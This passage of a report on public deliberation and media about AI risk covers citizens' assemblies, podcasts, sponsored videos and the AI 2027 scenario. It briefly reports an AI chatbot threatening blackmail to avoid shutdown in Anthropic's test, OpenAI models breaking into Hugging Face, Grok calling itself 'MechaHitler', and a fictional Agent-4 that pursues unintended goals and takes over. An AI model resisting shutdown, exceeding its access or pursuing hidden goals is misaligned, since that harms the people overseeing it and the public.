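Organisers typically write to thousands of random addresses. Most people ignore the letter. From those who accept, the organisers draw a second random sample, balanced to resemble the population in age, sex, education and region. The members read a briefing, question experts who disagree with each other, and discuss what they have learned in small moderated groups. Then they draft recommendations and vote on them.

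A deliberative poll takes a larger sample and doesn't ask participants to reach agreement. They fill in a questionnaire, read and discuss, and then answer the same questions in private, so organisers can measure how opinions changed. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the late 1980s, and organisers have since used it in over 50 countries, according to Democracy Technologies. Opinions can change a lot. In America in One Room, a deliberative poll of 523 American voters in 2019, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%.

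An ordinary survey records what people think before any such discussion. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indicators of how the public might judge different proposals. A lecture or a film gives people more to think about, but often from one side, and most of the audience can't answer back. Hearing only one side could make a large difference to what people think about AI risk. When AI Impacts printed counterarguments beneath its arguments, more people lowered their estimates of the danger than raised them. Panel members hear both sides and can ask an expert to respond to the other side. But a panel reaches a few dozen people, or at most a few thousand, and everyone else must decide whether to trust its members.

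### Six panels and what they discussed

| Panel | When | Members | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, Britain | Autumn 2023 | 11 | What should follow from a week of public events about AI |
| Meta's forum in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | October 2023 | 1,545 | How chatbots should treat their users |
| Belgian citizens' panel | February–April 2024 | 60 | The future of AI in the European Union |
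| Citizens' Assembly, French-speaking Switzerland | November 2025 | 40 | How to regulate and support the use of AI |
| Industry-wide forum in India and the United States | November 2025 | 503 | How people should use AI agents |
| Civic assembly, Snohomish County, Washington | By autumn 2026 | 40 | The county government's own use of AI |

The two forums were deliberative polls, and the social media company Meta sponsored the first. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) reports that the first forum's question was "What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?" By the end, most participants in each country said AI had had a positive effect. Most would also let a chatbot seem human, or remember earlier conversations, as long as users knew.

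The lab also surveyed a control group, which answered the questions twice without deliberating, to subtract any change due to the news or to answering twice. This comparison is less reliable than a randomised experiment if people who attend a discussion differ from those who don't. The full report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) therefore compares the two groups' backgrounds and their opinions before the event.

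In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Meta's governance director, Broxmeyer (2024), promised to publish the results and to hold a similar forum in several more countries. Meta kept both promises, though neither obliged it to change a chatbot. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* describes the follow-up forum, held in October 2024, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. A year later, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the industry-wide forum. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists its guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them.

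The Belgian government consulted a citizens' panel on AI while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU. AGE Platform Europe, a network of organisations for older people, reports that the panel's 60 randomly selected members met over three weekends. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues* summarises the nine key messages of their report as a call for AI that is responsible, ambitious and beneficial, and that leaves nobody behind. The Belgian EU Presidency's press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, acknowledges that there was "still some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

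Negotiators had settled the content of the Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met, so the panel could influence how officials applied the law, or what came after it, but hardly the law itself. In Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, one member said the panelists had put their hearts into the work and hoped for "concrete actions".

The British panel was much smaller. The campaign group Connected by Data convened it during the week of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and its 11 members attended the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside the summit. Their requests included a global body to govern AI and training for people whose work AI would change. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) reports that two members later spoke at a conference of the British technology industry, and that the group wrote a policy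 brief about involving the public. But the panel had no formal role in the summit, and no government had promised to respond to it.

### Whether lay people can handle the subject

All of these groups finished their work. Snohomish County's members approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations after working a combined total of over 1,000 hours, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. That is about 25 hours each, a quarter of what the Cambridge review board spent on recombinant DNA.

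Most of the published conclusions are fairly easy to agree with. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes the Swiss assembly's 20 proposals as centring on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. Few people oppose transparency until they have to give something up for it, so a harder test would make people choose between two good things.

In 2019, two British citizens' juries, whose members had no training in AI, wanted different things from it depending on its use. Researchers asked the 36 jurors, in Coventry and Manchester, to choose between imaginary AI systems, where the more accurate a system was, the less it could explain its decisions. For diagnosing a stroke or matching kidneys to patients, the jurors mostly preferred accuracy. For hiring and criminal justice, they cared at least as much about explanations. The distinction makes sense, since a stroke patient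 mostly wants the right treatment, while a rejected job applicant may want to challenge the decision.

The researchers had told the panel members how accurate each system was. Nobody can give a panel the equivalent figure for superintelligence, because respected experts put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from nearly zero to nearly certain. A panel's average guess would add little to that dispute, but its members could say how much risk they would accept and what evidence they would want before anyone built it.

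Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides the work in a similar way. Assemblies are well suited to setting out a society's values and tolerance for risk, and to judging afterwards whether institutions kept to them. They are badly suited to finding out why an AI system misbehaved, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. Officials have to act at once in an emergency, but an assembly could decide in advance what they may do. If an assembly had met before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, it could have said what kind of incident should make a company stop training, though it couldn't have traced the attack.

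### Hardly any discussion of catastrophe

None of the six panels had superintelligence or the loss of human control as its main question, and no panel chosen by lot seems to have done so by autumn 2026. The British panel came closest, because it met in the same week that ministers and executives were discussing extreme dangers at Bletchley Park. But the organisers of the AI Fringe had wanted to broaden the conversation beyond those dangers.

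The Swiss members worried most about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. They also called for "meaningful human control". In discussions of AI regulation, that phrase usually means that a person should be able to check and overrule a machine's decision about, say, a loan or a medical treatment, not that people should be able to keep control of a system that resists correction.

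The panels don't show that well-informed people stop worrying about extinction, or that deliberation makes people more alarmed. A group asked to decide how chatbots should treat their users can't easily answer that nobody should build a superintelligence. Meta's participants ended up fairly positive about AI, but they had spent their time discussing chatbots.

A deliberative poll on superintelligence could test both claims. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival. If that figure held after participants spent a weekend hearing from Geoffrey Hinton on one side and Yann LeCun on the other, it would be much better evidence of what people want than the survey alone. The figure might also fall sharply, which campaigners for a ban would need to know. Soares's lecture at Harvard did not provide such a test, because its audience had chosen to come and heard mainly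 one side.

### Briefings, volunteers and sponsors

The people who write the briefing strongly influence what a panel concludes. Most members know little about AI at the start, so they may never think of an option that the briefing leaves out. Organisers usually ask a committee with mixed views to check it, and the Belgian panel had an oversight committee. This works reasonably well when experts disagree about how much weight to give various facts, but on existential risk, Field found that they disagree about what kind of thing AI is. Opening a briefing with either "AI is a tool" or a graph of machines overtaking humans would favour one side. It would be fairer to let each camp write its own case and question the other's witnesses in front of the members, as the scientists did in Cambridge.

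Selection by lot doesn't make a panel fully random either, because people can refuse. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) says that Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office provided 7,000 random addresses. The survey before the assembly had 734 respondents. If all of them came from those addresses, about one person in ten replied, and fewer still would give up several days for an assembly. The people who would are probably more interested in AI and more used to speaking in meetings. Balancing a panel by age and education won't correct for this if interested people have different opinions about AI from uninterested people of the same age and education.

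Organisers can deal with some of this by balancing opinions as well. Climate Assembly UK, which six House of Commons committees commissioned in 2019, chose its members partly so that their level of concern about climate change matched the public's. A panel on superintelligence could do the same by asking potential members a question about extinction. It could also pay people for their time, which makes it easier for shift workers and parents to attend.

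A panel of 40 or 60 people is too small to estimate national opinion, even if its members are perfectly selected. With a simple random sample of 60 people, evenly split on a proposal, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. A small panel is useful for the proposals it makes and the reasons it gives for them. A deliberative poll can estimate opinion better, but Meta's 1,545 participants came from four countries, so the margin for each country would be about 5 points even if the groups were the same size.

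Company money creates a different problem. Meta paid for a forum on products it sells, and participants discussed a question that assumed it would keep selling them. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that designed and delivered the 2023 forum, says such forums are feasible and produce high-quality discussion and concrete recommendations. It may be right, but it was assessing its own work for a client. Stanford's involvement and the published report make it harder for Meta to misrepresent what people said, but they don't address questions the participants weren't asked, such as whether Meta should build more powerful models at all.

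Governments also have a stake. The Belgian Foreign Ministry says it organised the Belgian panel entirely by itself, at a time when the government was helping to steer EU policy on AI. The members still criticised the AI Act, which is a good sign.

### Whether anyone has to listen

None of these panels had binding power. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who designs citizens' assemblies, complains that AI companies keep running promising pilots and then dropping them. She recounts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023 to collect principles from about 1,000 Americans. Anthropic trained a model on these principles, and its answers were less biased in some areas than the standard model's. But a small internal team, with some outside experts, wrote the constitution that Anthropic published for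 its chatbot Claude in January 2026. OpenAI chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test ways of gathering public input, but Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI could have supported.

Landemore wants the companies to begin a worldwide consultation through their own chatbots, because no government can reach as many people as quickly. Discussions among people, and eventually a global citizens' assembly, would then correct the result. The first stage would put the companies in charge of collecting and summarising opinions about themselves. Landemore sees this danger and cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that AI models often express more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. Her plan depends on the later stages happening, but she says these companies tend to stop after the pilot.

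A panel that advises a company from outside has no way of learning what the company's internal rules allow, let alone changing them. For example, in August 2025, after Meta had held two forums on AI, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages.

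Government panels have a mixed record. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the French Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. The convention's members later gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion. Like the French convention, the assembly couldn't pass laws, but a parliamentary committee took up its proposal, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters approved the constitutional change that made legalisation possible.

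Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years and select three constitutions, the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. This would give ordinary people real influence without a new criminal law or a permanent veto. But experts in government and industry would prepare the council's three-month briefing, so the problem of who writes the briefing would arise again. The council would also have no say in how powerful models may become.

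A more ambitious proposal appeared in September 2026, soon after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang, recommend a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of laboratories and governments. They compare the AI race to the stag hunt in game theory, where hunters who stay together can catch a stag and eat for days, but each will chase a hare if he doubts that the others will stay. They argue that rival companies and countries would likewise all do better by slowing down together, and race only because they don't trust each other. Inspectors could check that everyone keeps to the agreed pace, but the rivals also need a witness they all believe.

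The comparison holds only if each government prefers a shared slowdown to a lead. If Washington or Beijing wants the lead more, it will keep racing even when it is certain the other has stopped, and no witness can change that. An assembly would also have to rely on inspectors for the facts. Its organisers could hardly select Chinese citizens by lot, or let them speak freely about their country's AI programme, without the consent of the Chinese government, yet the assembly is supposed to be independent of that government.

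## Podcasts and online video

Podcasts and videos about AI risk have reached many more people than all the citizens' panels on AI put together. But only the host can question the expert, and it is harder to tell what the audience learned.

### What long interviews do well and badly

The case for existential risk from AI has several steps, and each one invites an objection. Most people who hear that an AI system might resist being switched off will ask why anyone would build one that wanted to stay on. The answer prompts them to ask why developers can't simply train it to accept being switched off, and answering that raises another question. A three-minute news item has to stop at the first question, but a podcast guest with two hours can get through several.

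Hosts from outside the field help because they have much the same objections as their listeners and aren't embarrassed to raise them. They will also stop a guest who uses jargon. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. He learned to explain his work by talking to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), he tells a group of video makers that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to strangers like these.

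Listeners who spend hours every week listening to the same person often come to feel that they know them, and they trust what they hear. In a 2023 Pew survey, 87% of Americans who got news from podcasts expected it to be mostly accurate. Compared with news from other sources, 31% trusted it more and 15% trusted it less.

Hosts don't always earn that trust. Few have fact-checkers, and a host who knows little about AI can't tell when a guest has made a mistake or presented a disputed claim as settled. Most shows have one guest at a time, so listeners may hear a confident pessimist one week and miss the sceptic a month later. That could affect what they conclude, since AI Impacts' first small poll suggested that counterarguments make a difference. And people who find the subject silly will skip the episode, much as indifferent students skipped Soares's lecture at Harvard.

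### Yudkowsky on Bankless, Hinton on The Diary of a CEO

The cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, hosted by Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, released an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky titled "We're All Gonna Die" in February 2023, a month before the open letter calling for a pause. Adams warned listeners not to start it unless they were ready for an existential crisis, and said the interview had shaken him.

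The hosts were new to the subject, so Yudkowsky had to explain it from the beginning, and they could do little to challenge him. The most detailed challenge came a month later from Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he disputed, among other things, whether human evolution is a good guide to what training does to an AI system. He published it on LessWrong, where few cryptocurrency investors would have seen it.

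Adams and Hoffman invited a less pessimistic guest that April. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10% to 20%. He also said that the overall chance of doom soon after AI reached human level might be closer to 50%, and that figure made headlines. People who saw only the headline missed his explanation in the interview of how he got from one number to the other.

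The Diary of a CEO has a more general audience. Its host, the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, interviews people about business, health and relationships. He spoke to Geoffrey Hinton in June 2025. Hinton distinguished the risk of people misusing AI from the risk of AI systems that no longer need people. He said he had divided his savings between three banks in case of a cyberattack, and recommended plumbing as a career. He put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 10% to 20% and called this a gut feeling.

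Bartlett's title for the video included the words "We've Already Lost Control!", a much stronger claim than saying there is a one-in-ten or one-in-five chance of losing it. The wide-ranging conversation also made it hard to separate Hinton's expertise from his opinions. He knows as much as anyone about neural networks, but has no special knowledge of banks or the job market.

In December 2024 the BBC examined 15 of Bartlett's episodes about health and found an average of 14 harmful claims in each that went against extensive scientific evidence. His production company replied that it researched its guests and gave them freedom of expression. The BBC didn't look at AI, but a host who doesn't challenge guests on medicine, where the evidence is easy to find, is unlikely to do better on superintelligence, where there is less evidence to check claims against.

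### For Humanity

John Sherman had won a Peabody Award for television journalism at 29 and was running a media company, Storyfarm, when he read Yudkowsky's essay in *Time* in March 2023. A friend's post for Brockel Press quotes Sherman as saying that he was an optimist who loved technology and that this one article changed his outlook on the future.

Sherman started *For Humanity* that autumn for people with no technical background. *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity* lists the first episodes, including two that explained why researchers can't yet control AI systems or see how they work inside. Another two were an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who puts the risk at 99%. In the seventh, "Moms Talk AI Extinction Risk", Sherman asked mothers what they thought. These episodes lasted 28 to 53 minutes, and he released a short trailer a few days before most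 of them. By spring 2025, an episode could last an hour and three-quarters.

Sherman said the programme was neither journalism nor opinion, but simply strung together facts that pointed to "the unthinkable probable outcome, the end of all life on earth". But most of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys thought such an outcome unlikely.

Sherman's sixth episode used highlights from a debate held in Toronto that June. He called Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, who argued that AI was an existential threat, "Team Save Us", and their opponents, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, "Team Kill Us". His listeners heard both sides, but with labels that strongly favoured one. The audience in the hall, which did not hear those labels, moved slightly towards the sceptics, with the share who saw an existential threat falling from 67% to 64%.

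Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* credits the show with more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers after 18 months. The announcement doesn't explain how Sherman gained them, but his trailers and his experience as a professional filmmaker probably helped. He also exchanged publicity with related channels and asked listeners for donations of $1 to $100 a month. People can subscribe without listening, so the number doesn't show how many heard an hour-long episode. On Castbox, a podcast app, the page for The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* showed 21 subscribers and 161 plays. Few people use Castbox, so this is weak evidence of a small audience, but it suggests that most of the show's following was on YouTube.

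As the show grew, Sherman became a campaigner as well as an interviewer. In a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, he interviews Holly Elmore of PauseAI US (Fortune, 2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who blames talk of doom for radicalising activists, says Elmore never advocates violence in the film but does raise the stakes.

#### A short appointment

The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman in the spring of 2025 as its national spokesman, to make AI risk a "kitchen-table conversation" and to start a network of podcasts, some using humour or appealing to parents. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said the public deserved to know about superintelligence and to have a say in it. In the same announcement, Sherman said extinction would mean "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". The Center advises supporters in its own guide to avoid hyperbole, but it had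 evidently decided that a blunter speaker could reach people whom its usual style did not.

The appointment seems to have lasted only a few weeks. The notes for the 12 May 2025 episode give Sherman's title at the Center, but the next episode, which The AI Risk Network dates to 5 June, describes him only as a journalist and AI-risk communicator. Its timestamps include a "Clear Non-Violence Statement" and the announcement of a new organisation.

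The available account of what happened is second-hand. In *dirk's quick takes*, a forum user, dirk, cites a post on X by another podcaster, Liron Shapira. According to Shapira, the Center fired Sherman for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood how great the risk was. Another user attributes the firing to a compilation of clips from the show.

Some people on the forum thought the Center had wrongly given in to a pressure campaign over a remark that was reasonable in context. One commenter replied that unstable listeners might hear encouragement in such a remark, whatever the speaker meant. Another pointed out that an organisation trying to get laws passed needs allies whom the remark would embarrass.

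As reported, Sherman's remark was a prediction and did not call for violence. It was still a serious problem for a national spokesman, because legislators and journalists would reasonably treat his words as the Center's. Long, unscripted conversations make this problem worse, because someone who talks for an hour or more in every episode will eventually say something that sounds terrible in a 15-second clip. Many more people may see the clip than heard the conversation.

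Some ties remained, since the show was still sending viewers to a petition on the Center's website late that summer. Sherman's new organisation, the AI Risk Network, had announced five shows by July. One is *Warning Shots*, a weekly news programme that he presents with Shapira and Michael Zafiris. In June 2026, the Center announced that Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Meta and the trading app Robinhood, would be its head of public engagement (Center for AI Safety, 2026). She had two decades of experience in communications and public affairs, a much more conventional background for the job than Sherman's.

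#### Data centres and "AI husbands"

By 2026 the show covered more than extinction, although it was still described as "solely" about that. Sherman interviewed a mother of five who called a version of ChatGPT her "AI husband" and grieved when OpenAI withdrew it. He also spoke to a former tobacco lobbyist about how industries defeat regulation, and to Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, about using job losses and harm to young people to introduce the larger danger. Another guest, the journalist Jacob Ward, discussed how AI may weaken people's ability to think for themselves. One topic listed in the notes for Ward's episode is why a focus on extinction alone puts people off.

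Sherman himself was no less worried. In April 2026 he put the chance of doom within two to five years at 75% to 80%. He seems to have been looking for allies who had come to the subject in a different way, as some campaign groups advise.

Sherman's conversation with Elena Schlossberg, who has fought data centres in northern Virginia for 12 years, shows how this can work. According to The AI Risk Network's account, she had never heard the argument about extinction laid out that way. She didn't accept that AI would become self-aware, but she could imagine people relying on a system that triggered a catastrophe by mistake. She also wanted to slow the industry down by making companies pay the full cost of their electricity. Sherman asked how people at one of her meetings would react if he talked about extinction for ten minutes, and she thought it would open some eyes. Her answer is encouraging,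 but she had just spent most of an hour with a friendly host, and her neighbours might be less receptive to a short talk at a meeting about power lines.

Another episode from that spring shows how a guest's guess can turn into a rule. Sherman asked Jon Billow, who works for a firm that supplies electrical equipment to data centres, how long a project would really take if a company promised it in a year. Billow said that if he had to bet, he would say five to seven years. In its summary, the network called this "a factor of five to seven" and told readers to multiply whatever timeline they had been given. xAI said in 2024 that it had built its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days, so the rule clearly fails for at least some projects, and a fact-checker would probably have questioned it. Billow knows his trade, though, and he may well be right about equipment shortages.

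### The Last Invention

The audio company Longview released the podcast *The Last Invention* in autumn 2025. Andy Mills and Gregory Warner, who made it, combined many interviews into a history of the dispute over AI. The title comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

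The series opens with a tip about an alleged plot in Silicon Valley to hand government over to AI. As the reporters try to check it, they are drawn into a wider argument among three groups. Accelerationists want to build superintelligence quickly, "doomers" want to stop it, and those the reporters call scouts expect it to come and want society to prepare.

A narrative series deals with two weaknesses of the long interview. The producers can put a sceptic's answer directly after the claim it answers, and they can leave out anything they fail to confirm. A listener who would never sit through a lecture on alignment may also stay to find out what happens next. However, listeners depend heavily on the judgment of the producers, who may use only 40 seconds of a two-hour interview. Listeners may then miss the hesitations, contradictions and evasions they could hear in an uncut interview.

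A good story can also make its producers less careful. Mills had earlier helped make *Caliphate*, a *New York Times* series about Islamic State. In 2020 the newspaper concluded that the series had relied too much on a man whose account it couldn't verify, and returned the series' Peabody Award. *The Last Invention* runs less of this risk because it relies on many people whose views are on the public record. But sorting them into three camps may make their opinions look tidier than they are.

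### Paying for another channel's audience

Campaigners who can't build an audience themselves can pay creators who already have one. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and the first months of 2026. One video it paid another channel to make received 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to produce material on AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators on condition that 60% of what they made during it was about AI's effects on society.

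Such funding can support videos that reach people who would not look for a podcast about extinction. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, makes TikTok videos about AI and work. She said being in San Francisco made her realise "who is not in the room". About 70% of her viewers are women, and many are in East Africa or the African diaspora.

A sponsor pays partly for the audience's trust in the presenter, who may not share the sponsor's opinion. Hank Green, who runs *SciShow*, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other side seriously. He has also interviewed people with various views without payment. Viewers of the sponsored episode would have understood it better if they had known his opinion. Sponsorship also gives opponents an easy answer. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial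 Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Paid videos can't be the main reason, because most of the rise in Americans' concern came in 2023, before this spending began.

Some versions of a message get more views on YouTube than others. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, made a video about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. The word had a basis in Anthropic's paper, which included an artificial test where models could let a fictional executive die, but anyone who saw only the title would not know that the test was artificial. Spartz has since moved from industry news to stories about how AI might take over, because he thinks stories evoke a more primitive emotion.

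### Viewer minutes per dollar

Donors who pay for videos want to know which channels give the most for their money. Austin and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), made a first attempt at an answer for Manifund, a website through which donors fund such projects. The basic unit is the viewer minute, one minute of one person watching. For any channel,

viewer minutes per dollar = views × length × share watched / cost.

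Take a channel with 507,000 views of videos that last 27 minutes on average, where viewers watch a third of each video and the whole channel has cost $20,000. It has produced

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 ≈ 4.56 million viewer minutes,

and dividing by $20,000 gives about 228 viewer minutes per dollar.

For comparison, a donor could pay people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch, which would buy 10 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch estimates that promoting an existing video on YouTube buys about 8 minutes per dollar, as did a half-minute advertisement in the 2025 Super Bowl. These comparisons leave out the cost of making the video or advertisement, but they suggest that a good channel attracts much more attention than the same money would buy directly.

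One viewer's minute may be worth more than another's, so Abramovitch multiplied each result by three weights. The first is for the audience. An average person scores 1, and someone with more influence or promise scores more, up to perhaps a billion for a video that only the president of the United States watches. The second measures how well the video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a British YouTuber who has explained AI safety for about a decade. The third runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how much the rater agrees with the message.

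The weights can reverse the ranking. Abramovitch estimated that Miles's videos produced 31.6 million viewer minutes for $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12. Miles scores 1 for conveying the message, because his videos are the standard of comparison. The table also uses a score of 1 for his message itself, which is an assumption, and the example channel's weights of 4, 0.4 and 0.75 are invented.

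| Method | Channel in the example | Robert Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer minutes per dollar, no weights | 228 | 32 |
| All three weights | 274 | 379 |
| Every viewer counts equally, other two weights kept | 68 | 32 |

Miles comes out ahead only when his viewers are given more weight than other people's. Abramovitch rated them so highly because, when he asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, almost everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field partly because of him. But Abramovitch found nearly all of these people at two San Francisco social gatherings that attract people interested in AI safety, so the sample was a poor one for finding out who informs the public, though good for finding out who recruits researchers.

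How much weight to give each viewer depends on what the videos are for. Someone who wants more safety researchers should give a computer science student more weight than a retired bus driver, but someone who thinks everyone has a right to a say in whether superintelligence gets built should weight them equally.

#### Errors and objections

The sharpest criticism came from Michaël Trazzi, who interviews AI researchers on The Inside View and whose channels had scored badly. He pointed out that Abramovitch had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, which was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel. About 12 million of those views were for short films on subjects such as autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and the podcast itself had about a million. The ranking also listed Trazzi's TikTok clips at 18 viewer minutes per dollar. By his own count, they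 had 4.15 million viewer minutes, or 160 per dollar even using Abramovitch's cost figure of $26,000.

Where creators hadn't supplied data, Abramovitch assumed that people watched a third of every video. Trazzi said that viewers watched about 40% of one of his good 12-minute videos, but an average of only 12% of his most popular podcasts. At those rates, people watch about five minutes of the short video and an average of about 14 minutes of a two-hour interview, but most of them probably leave the interview long before the guest has dealt with the harder objections.

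Costs are also difficult to count. Abramovitch subtracted a channel's income from its costs, on the reasonable grounds that advertisers and sponsors pay only for programmes that people want. The podcast Cognitive Revolution had cost an estimated $750,000 and earned $500,000, so he divided its viewer minutes by $250,000, which tripled its score. A channel that earned back nearly all its costs would get an extremely high score, even if its videos taught people nothing. He acknowledged that this case "somewhat breaks" his formula.

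Another reader questioned whether an hour of one person's attention is worth 30 times as much as two minutes. By this measure, 4 million people who watch for an hour count for more than 100 million who watch for two minutes, although the second group might learn the most important point. The ranking places very short videos low partly because it uses this unit.

Rational Animations, which makes detailed animated films, had the most views of any channel on the list but came eighth because it had spent nearly $4.4 million. Abramovitch accepted corrections, published his spreadsheet so that others could change the weights, and said the ranking shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. The ranking is most useful for showing donors which judgments they are making. The unweighted figures can reveal that a channel spends extravagantly, but Trazzi found errors easily large enough to account for a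 twofold or threefold difference between channels.

### AI in Context

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, started the YouTube channel AI in Context in 2025. The first video, presented by Aric Floyd, dramatised *AI 2027*, a written scenario about how AI might escape human control within a few years. The nonprofit hoped the video would get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. The second video was about the day Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, began calling itself "MechaHitler". The nonprofit published its own review of both videos that December.

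| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Total cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The first video gained more subscribers than *For Humanity* had in its first 18 months. It produced about 525 viewer minutes per dollar, and the second about 144. These figures depend on the value placed on staff time. In September 80,000 Hours had told Abramovitch that the first video cost $126,000, which would raise its figure to about 667 minutes per dollar. Neither estimate seems to include the years of work behind the organisation's newsletter, which announced the video to 500,000 people. A new creator with $160,000 couldn't expect the same result.

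The team thinks the first video did well because it told a story, looked like a film and had a presenter who understood the subject. The team also tested different titles and thumbnails after the launch, which it calls crucial. A recommendation from Hank Green seems to have mattered less. He urged his followers to watch the second video twice, but the team saw no clear effect on views.

The team acknowledges in the review that little is known about the value of this viewing. It guesses that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. At the lower end, the equivalent of one hour's reading would cost $33 for the first video and $117 for the second. The organisation says this would still compare well with other programmes it considers worthwhile, but a hundredfold range leaves a lot of room for error. The team wants viewers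 to do something after watching but hasn't decided what. When a reader asked how it would know whether the videos had worked, the team replied that this was its biggest open question.

Other critics were more concerned about accuracy. One argued that viewers of the first video would not learn how much the scenario depended on its authors' personal guesses, or that many AI researchers doubted its assumptions. Another complained that the video told a story without making an argument. Some YouTube commenters also found it too speculative or alarmist, although 97% of its ratings were positive. Viewers who enjoyed the story could easily have concluded that experts had predicted these events, when the authors had described only one way things might go.

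80,000 Hours already gives people career advice, so it could ask new applicants whether they had seen either video and what they remembered. It would learn whether the videos attract future researchers, but very little about the millions of viewers who are not looking for a new job.

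## Books, films and news reports

Publishers and film studios usually know only how many copies or tickets they sold, whereas 80,000 Hours knows how long people watched its videos. Researchers have rarely surveyed the audience for a book or film about AI risk, so the best evidence on how such works can affect people comes from a television film about nuclear war that American researchers studied in 1983.

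### AI 2027

The first AI in Context video took its story from *AI 2027*, a website the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *AI 2027* imagines the next few years of AI month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, until a system called Agent-4 does most of the research and has goals nobody meant to give it. A small committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival catches up. In one ending the committee keeps using it, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other the committee slows down and builds a safer system, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

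According to the summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the team drew on trends, war games, expert comments and experience at OpenAI, where its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work. Almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks, and team members appeared on the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork and the conservative Glenn Beck's show. Video adaptations also did well. 80,000 Hours mentions one by the BBC World Service that was unusually successful for the broadcaster, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna that did about eight times as well as her average.

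Forecasters disputed the dates. One of the team's methods projected the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and every later one takes 10% less time than the last. Even an infinite number of doublings would then take only

6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months,

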